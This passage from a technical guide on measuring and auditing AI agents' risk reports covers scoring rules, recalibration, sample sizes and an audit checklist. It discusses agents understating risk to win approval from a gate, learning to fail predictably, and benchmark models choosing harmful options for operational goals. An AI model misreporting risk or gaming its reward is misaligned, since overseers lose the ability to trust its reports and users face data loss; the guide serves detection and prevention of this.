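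Zeng and colleagues compare a prediction made before an action with a later label of whether the action advanced the task. That label doesn't measure risk, because a command that deletes the wrong backup may still advance the task, while a harmless command, such as listing the files in an empty folder, may not.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports excellent calibration for a risk score, with an ECE of 0.013 and a Brier score of about 0.04. A small statistical model, not the agent, computes the score from nine features of the agent's plan, such as whether any step is irreversible. The plans and their "safe" or "unsafe" labels came from nine templates, and nobody ran the plans to see what happened. So the score estimates the chance that a plan is labelled "unsafe", and its calibration depends on how well the templates represent real plans. On AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless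 tasks often use the same tools, the full system did no better than its fixed rules alone.

*ManagerBench* (2025) asked models to rate on a seven-point scale which of two options was more harmful. Their ratings were similar to people's, yet many of the models still chose harmful options when those served an operational goal. The ratings measure severity rather than probability and can't be checked against outcomes. But they suggest that a model that picks a dangerous action has often recognised the danger, so if it reports a low risk, the reason may not be ignorance.

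The trading study described earlier compared agents' proposals with a filter rather than with losses. Developers therefore have evidence about related predictions but almost none about the one that matters for a gate, partly because serious harms are rare and careful testers prevent them. But a developer could run thousands of migrations on copies of a database, some with planted faults, and compare the agent's reports with the data losses.

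### Forecasting events

Researchers have measured forecasts of public events more thoroughly, and on newer models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents on 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from company earnings to drug approvals. The agents could search only material published before that date. The table converts the paper's scores back to ordinary Brier scores.

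| Model | Brier score, no search | Brier score, with search | ECE, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.139 |

GPT-6 Astra's ECE is about as low as this test can show, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 is nearly as accurate but has almost twice the ECE, so accuracy on such questions doesn't guarantee calibration. Search lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models. The small Qwen model's ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139, even though its Brier score improved.

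On the 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three models scored slightly better than the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models on average did worse than if they had always answered 50%, with or without search. Some of these errors came from mistaken public information, for instance when every published forecast of a film's opening weekend was too high.

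Without search, models do little better than a base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information. On events after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast of the average outcome. The larger of two older Qwen models roughly matched the constant forecast, and the smaller one did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

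The gap between language models and human forecasters has narrowed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting systems. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record (lower is better). The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) adds that entrants receive the market price on the market questions, and that none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August.

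A contest with current human forecasts supports the parity claim. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These contests measure accuracy, which includes calibration but doesn't isolate it. Forecasting is also an easier setting for honest reports than a migration, because news and expert opinion cover the events, similar events have happened before, and the forecaster isn't judging its own work. The agent studies above used older models, none later than GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the model.

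### Why a low calibration error on rare harms proves little

In most of these measurements the bad outcome is common, so the direction of the error may not be the same for rare harms. Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex reported an average failure risk of 30% on tasks that it failed 65% of the time. If it also reported 30% for migrations that lose data 5% of the time, it would overstate the risk sixfold. The untrained household agent described earlier similarly overstated the chance of a rare success.

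Measuring the ECE on real migrations would not necessarily settle the matter, because an agent can get a low ECE on rare harms by always reporting zero. If one action in 1,000 does harm, that agent's ECE is 0.001, lower than any figure in this section.

Equal-width bins make the problem worse, because all reports below 10% usually share one bin. In the batch of 900 routine migrations with a 1% risk and 100 awkward ones with a 41% risk, an agent could get the risks backwards, reporting 5.6% for the routine ones and zero for the awkward ones. Its average report would be 5%, the same as the average loss rate, so its ECE would be zero apart from chance variation in the number of losses, even though its AUROC would be about 0.12, far worse than guessing.

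A measurement error can also make a model appear well calibrated. *SMARTCAL* (2024) describes a case in which the evaluation program recorded a confidence of zero whenever it couldn't find the tool use in a model's output. The model's answers were nearly all wrong, so the zeros matched the outcomes and the model appeared perfectly calibrated.

Even a well-designed measure needs many cases to detect an error. Suppose an agent reports a 1% risk for every migration and the true risk is 2%. The chance that 100 migrations pass without a loss is 13%, and that result would make the agent look too cautious. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 800 migrations. If the agent reports 0.1% and the true risk is 0.2%, the evaluator needs about 8,000.

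## Choosing a rule and checking the reports in use

A developer whose regret signal rewards misreporting can replace the signal's formula and retrain the agent, or keep the agent and correct its reports afterwards. Either fix can fail, so the developer also needs to check the agent's reports while it is in use.

### A rule strong enough for rare harms

The Brier score is the simplest replacement, but it gives a weak incentive when the harm is rare. Suppose the agent believes a migration has a 1% risk of data loss and reports 0.1%. Its expected Brier penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is less than 1% of the honest agent's penalty. Its expected log penalty rises by

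0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014,

which is a quarter of the honest agent's penalty.

The raw numbers exaggerate the difference, because a developer can multiply either score by any constant. It is more useful to compare how each score treats errors at different levels of risk. The Brier score penalizes understating a risk by 0.9 percentage points equally whether the true risk is 1% or 50%, while the log score penalizes the error at 1% almost 90 times as much as the error at 50%. If an agent reports on both safe and dangerous actions, training on the Brier score will therefore do little to correct errors about the safe ones. Both scores still need many cases to reveal such errors, because losses are rare. If every migration has a 1% risk, the honest report's average advantage over a report of 0.1% reaches twice its standard error after about 2,000 migrations under the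 Brier score and 1,100 under the log score.

Earthquake forecasters have the same problem. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. An agent that ignores a 1% risk outscores one that reports 3% on average, although most developers would rather have the second agent. The honest report still has the best average score, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the score to calibrate forecasts because it over-encourages very small or zero probabilities. But Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found that conclusions about forecasters vary greatly across strictly proper rules, so the choice deserves some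 thought.

The log score has the opposite weakness. If an agent reports a risk of one in a million and the migration then loses data, the penalty is 13.8, about as much as an agent that honestly reports a 1% risk would expect to accumulate over 250 migrations. One such case can dominate a batch of training data, so developers usually limit the penalty, but some ways of doing this make the score improper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that a log score with a floor under the probabilities is no longer proper in general.

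Suppose the program replaces any probability below 1% with 1% inside the logarithm. All reports from 0 to 1% then get the same penalty if the migration loses data, but a lower report still gets a smaller penalty if it doesn't. The agent therefore does best by reporting zero whenever it believes the risk is below about 2.7%. The safe method is to clip the report before calculating the penalty for either outcome, so that a report of zero counts as 1% in both. The table shows both methods with a limit of 0.1%, for an agent that believes the risk is 1%.

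| Rule | Largest penalty | Added by reporting 0.1% | Added by reporting 0 | Effect on very small beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | honest report is best |
| Log | no limit | 0.0141 | infinite | honest report is best |
| Log, report clipped to 0.1%–99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | below 0.1%, all reports up to 0.1% tie |
| Log, floor of 0.1% inside the logarithm | 6.9 | 0.0141 | 0.0131 | below about 0.27%, zero is best |

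If the same reward also depends on success, the log score needs a small weight, or the agent may get more reward by failing predictably.

### Putting weight where the gates are

Clipping can also concentrate a score on the decisions that matter. Every proper score is an average over gates. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a plausible range of gates, in response to medical statisticians' complaint that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use. For gates between 5% and 20%, the developer moves any report outside that range to the nearer end and then applies the Brier score. The result is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0% and 5% get the same score. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score makes it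 strictly proper.

A smooth weight avoids the cut-offs. The two-parameter family in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* gives a gate at t the weight t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1), with α and β positive. For database migrations, α = 1 and β = 20 would be a reasonable choice, since 99% of the weight then falls on gates below 20%. With the total weight set to 1, the penalties are

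harm: (20/21)(1 − r)²¹

no harm: (1 − (1 − r)²¹)/21 − r(1 − r)²⁰

Neither can exceed 1. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% adds about 18 times as much to the expected penalty as it does under a Brier score with the same total weight. But this score barely distinguishes a report of 60% from one of 90%. If an untrained agent starts with very high reports, the developer should mix in some of the ordinary Brier score so that training can lower them.

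These weights depend on the gate, not on the outcome. If a developer who worries about disasters reviews only the cases that ended in one, an agent that always reports 100% looks perfect. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and his co-authors call this the forecaster's dilemma and recommend proper weighted scores to avoid it.

### Correcting reports without retraining

A developer who knows how a formula distorted the reports may be able to correct them with arithmetic. For example, if a squared gap counted missed harm W times as much, the developer divides the reported odds by W. With W = 5, this corrects a report of 21% to 5%.

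This correction works only if training moved the reports to the formula's best values. If the agent still reports an honest 5%, dividing its odds by 5 gives about 1%, which understates the risk, the error the correction was meant to prevent. The correction also fails if W varied from case to case, as it does when the penalty depends on the number of records lost.

A safer approach is to fit the correction to recorded outcomes. Platt scaling, in the form that suits probabilities, fits two numbers, A and B, in

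ln(odds of harm) = A × ln(reported odds) + B.

Dividing the odds by W is the special case A = 1 and B = −ln W, and undoing the cubed gap is the case A = 2 and B = 0. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits any step function from reports to observed frequencies that never decreases, so it can correct distortions that no simple formula describes.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, used isotonic regression on a model's stated confidence in its answers to PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. The ECE fell from 0.618 to 0.029. They then put the corrected number in the agent's prompt and let it decide whether looking up the answer was worth the cost, so the correction stayed separate from the choice of action. (The ECE alone doesn't show how informative the corrected numbers were.)

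Isotonic regression needs many recorded harms. It assigns a corrected risk of exactly zero to every report below the lowest one that preceded a loss, which is dangerous if a gate relies on the corrected risk. Hossain and colleagues had only 60 cases for fitting the correction to their risk score for agents' plans. They chose Platt scaling because it had the lower ECE and was less likely to overfit so few cases, although isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041).

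No correction can restore information that the reports have lost. In the batch of 900 migrations with a 1% risk and 100 with a 41% risk, an agent trained on the absolute gap reports zero for all of them. Refitting turns every zero into 5%, which is calibrated but doesn't let a 10% gate separate the two groups. If the developer had weighted missed harm by 5, the agent would have reported 0 for the routine migrations and 1 for the awkward ones, and refitting would recover 1% and 41%. That works only because the two groups happen to lie on opposite sides of 16.7%, the risk at which the report switches from 0 to 1. Refitting can't recover differences in risk between migrations on the same side.

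Corrections also go out of date. The developer should refit them after each change to the model, the prompt or the kind of work, and should drop the old correction when retraining the agent on a proper score.

### Caution belongs in the gate

A developer who wants extra caution can lower the gate instead of distorting the score. Suppose a backup is worth making when the risk is above 2.5%, but the developer doubts the reports and wants to be safer. Doubling the penalty for missed harm doubles the odds the agent reports, so the system makes a backup whenever the agent believes the risk is above about 1.3%. If the agent reports honestly, lowering the gate to about 1.3% without changing the score leads to the same decisions.

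Lowering the gate is more practical than changing the score because it takes only a moment and doesn't require retraining. Anyone else who reads the reports also still gets honest probabilities, provided the agent has no stake in approval. If it does, a lower gate may lead it to report lower risks.

### Comparing reports with outcomes

The most useful check is a reliability table, which groups cases by reported risk and compares each group with its outcomes. Suppose an agent knows the risks in the batch of 1,000 migrations but learned its reports from a squared gap with W = 5. On average, its table looks like this:

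| Reported risk | Migrations | Losses predicted by the reports | Actual losses | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 900 | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| 77.7% | 100 | 78 | 41 | 41% |

The reported odds are five times the observed odds in both rows. This shared ratio suggests that the signal puts extra weight on missed harm, which can be corrected by dividing the reported odds by five.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, from 1973, separates this kind of error from a lack of information. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each report and the loss rate among cases with that report. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between those loss rates and the overall rate. In this batch the overall rate is 5%, so

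Brier score = 0.0475 + calibration term − discrimination term.

| Reports for routine and awkward migrations | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 41% (honest) | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0331 |
| 4.8% and 77.7% (W = 5) | 0.0147 | 0.0144 | 0.0478 |
| 5% and 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0% and 0% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 5.6% and 0% (backwards) | 0.0187 | 0.0144 | 0.0518 |

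The W = 5 agent does slightly worse than the natural benchmark, a constant report of the base rate, although it ranks the migrations as well as possible. A developer who looked only at the total would discard a good predictor that one line of arithmetic could correct. As the last row shows, the discrimination term measures how well the reports separate the two groups but not which group got the higher reports, so the AUROC is worth checking too.

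Beating a constant prediction is easy when some tasks are much harder than others. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested programs that read a coding agent's unfinished run and predict whether it will fail. Across 2,840 runs by seven models, the programs had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on the share of other models that failed the same task reached 0.92. Adding information from the run made practically no difference once a predictor included the task's difficulty and the model's identity.

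For migrations, the equivalent benchmark is a list of past loss rates for each kind of change. If the agent's reports don't predict losses better than that list, they probably add no information about the particular script. Shi and Assunção studied separate text classifiers, so their result doesn't show that agents' own reports have this weakness, but it does show how easily an auditor could miss it.

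### How many cases a check needs

The figure of about 800 migrations for telling a true 2% risk from a reported 1% comes from a standard approximation. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the reports are right, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the error when they are wrong, the number of cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(r(1 − r)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − r)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for those two chances. With r = 0.01 and p = 0.02, this is (0.1637 + 0.1179)/0.01, squared, or 793. An exact test on the number of losses needs slightly more, about 900.

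| Reported risk | True risk | Cases needed | Losses predicted by the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 8 |

A check can usually detect a doubled risk once the reports predict about eight losses. Smaller errors take far more data to detect. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for reports away from the ends of the scale, the number of cases needed grows with the square of 1/Δ, where Δ is the size of the misreport, so halving the error quadruples the number of cases. The number grows only with 1/Δ at the ends of the scale. An agent that reports exactly zero is easier to catch because a single loss refutes the report. If the true risk is 1%, 161 migrations give an 80% chance of seeing at least one loss.

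When reports vary, the evaluator can add them up to predict the number of losses and compare that with the actual number. If outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the number of losses is the square root of the sum of r(1 − r) over all the reports. For the batch of 1,000, honest reports add up to 50 predicted losses with a standard deviation of 5.8, so 60 losses would be grounds for suspicion. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so the evaluator should repeat the test within groups chosen without looking at the reports, such as migrations of large tables.

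To compare two agents, Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between their average scores and declaring no preference if the interval includes zero. When harms are rare, declaring no preference will often be correct.

If real losses are too rare, runs on copies with planted faults can supply more. Losses will be more common in these runs than in real work, so the evaluator has to weight the results by how often each kind of case really occurs. The live data also lacks outcomes for blocked migrations, which the developer can get by running them on copies or occasionally letting one through at random.

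### Asking with and without a stake

The evaluator can also test for an incentive directly, without outcome data, by showing the agent the same migration in two fresh sessions. In one, the evaluator tells the agent that a report of 10% or more will block the migration. In the other, the evaluator says that the report is only for the records and a different system will decide. If the agent reports lower risk when approval depends on its report, the incentive to get approval is probably affecting what it reports.

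This takes far fewer cases than a calibration check. Suppose repeated reports on the same migration vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two reports then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and 100 pairs are enough to detect an average shift of about one point with the error rates used above. Varying the stated gate strengthens the test. If the reports bunch just below 5% when the gate is 5%, and just below 10% when it is 10%, the evidence probably doesn't support both sets of reports.

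A shift in the reports can have an innocent cause. Mentioning a gate may suggest to the agent that someone will review the script, and a review would lower the risk. The two sets of instructions should therefore describe the same safeguards. Finding no shift is weaker evidence than finding one. Training with a gate may have lowered the risk the agent reports in every setting, even where nothing depends on the report, and the agent may not believe the assurance that its reports have no consequences.

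### Ignorance and misreporting

Ye and colleagues split an agent's forecast regret into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding the available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating something other than what the collected evidence supports.

An agent that reports 5% for every migration in the batch has a Brier score 0.0144 worse than the best possible. This whole difference is an information gap if the agent never opened the log that separates routine migrations from awkward ones, and a reporting gap if it read the log and reported 5% anyway.

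To tell the two gaps apart, the evaluator can give the evidence that an agent collected to a second model with no stake in the decision, and ask it for the risk. Ye and colleagues used swaps of this kind on agents that research and forecast public events, and found that their training had improved both the search for evidence and the reports based on it. Together with the stake test, a swap suggests what to repair:

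| Second reader, given the same evidence | Agent's reports when approval is at stake | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| no more accurate | unchanged | missing information | more evidence, such as a trial run on a copy |
| more accurate | unchanged | poor use of the evidence | recalibration, or training on a proper score |
| more accurate | lower | an incentive to understate risk | a change to the reward or the gate |

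Even the last row doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive. A stronger second reader may also detect things the agent could not have understood, so the test is worth repeating with a fresh copy of the agent's own model.

### Accurate prediction and actual prevention

Honest and accurate reports are useful only if the response to them reduces harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's attempt would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the agent's next input.

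On HotpotQA questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% or less. GLM-4.7 did not improve, and Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse. The interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and the largest statistically significant gain there was 2.8 percentage points.

The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let f be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, v the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate changes by

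fv − (1 − f)d,

which is positive only if f is above d/(v + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, v was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would pay only if more than 82% of tasks failed. About 89% did, and the full test confirmed the predicted gain. The estimate of d is shaky, though, since a failure rate of 89% leaves only five or six successes among 50 tasks.

A better predictor would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only on HotpotQA attempts that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Most of the damage came from interrupting attempts that were going well, especially in the first two steps. The study used simple interventions, and more careful ones might spoil fewer attempts.

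Shi and Assunção add that the right response depends on why a run is failing. A retry can help when a run is failing by chance, but does little when the task is beyond the model. In their data, the alarms mostly identified hard tasks and weak models, where a retry is least likely to work. Any test of a response should also allow the same number of attempts with and without the alarm, because a second attempt helps even without one.

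When migrations have a 5% risk of losing data, a warning that would rescue 60% of the ones that were going to lose it does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than about 3% of the others to fail. This counts both kinds of failure equally. A backup is a much better response because, although it takes an hour, it doesn't harm migrations that would have succeeded.

### Audit checklist

1. Find the number that finally reaches the model, after any weighting, clipping or normalisation, and run the expected-score test on it.
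2. List everything else the agent gains or loses through its report, including approval, task credit and the treatment of blocked actions.
3. Make sure that a program the agent can't edit records the outcomes.
4. For rare harms, use a log score with clipped reports or a score weighted towards low gates.
5. Set the gate from the costs of the two errors, and keep those costs out of the score.
6. Build a reliability table, and compare the Brier score with a constant report and with past loss rates for each kind of action.
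7. Add up the reports. If they predict fewer than about eight losses, a clean record says little about whether the true risk is twice as high.
8. Ask for the same risks with and without a stake, and with the gate in different places.
9. Check task success on the hardest cases, in case the agent has learned to fail predictably.
10. Try the response to a high report on a small scale, and count the tasks it spoils as well as those it rescues.
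11. Repeat the checks after every change to the model, the prompt or the kind of work.
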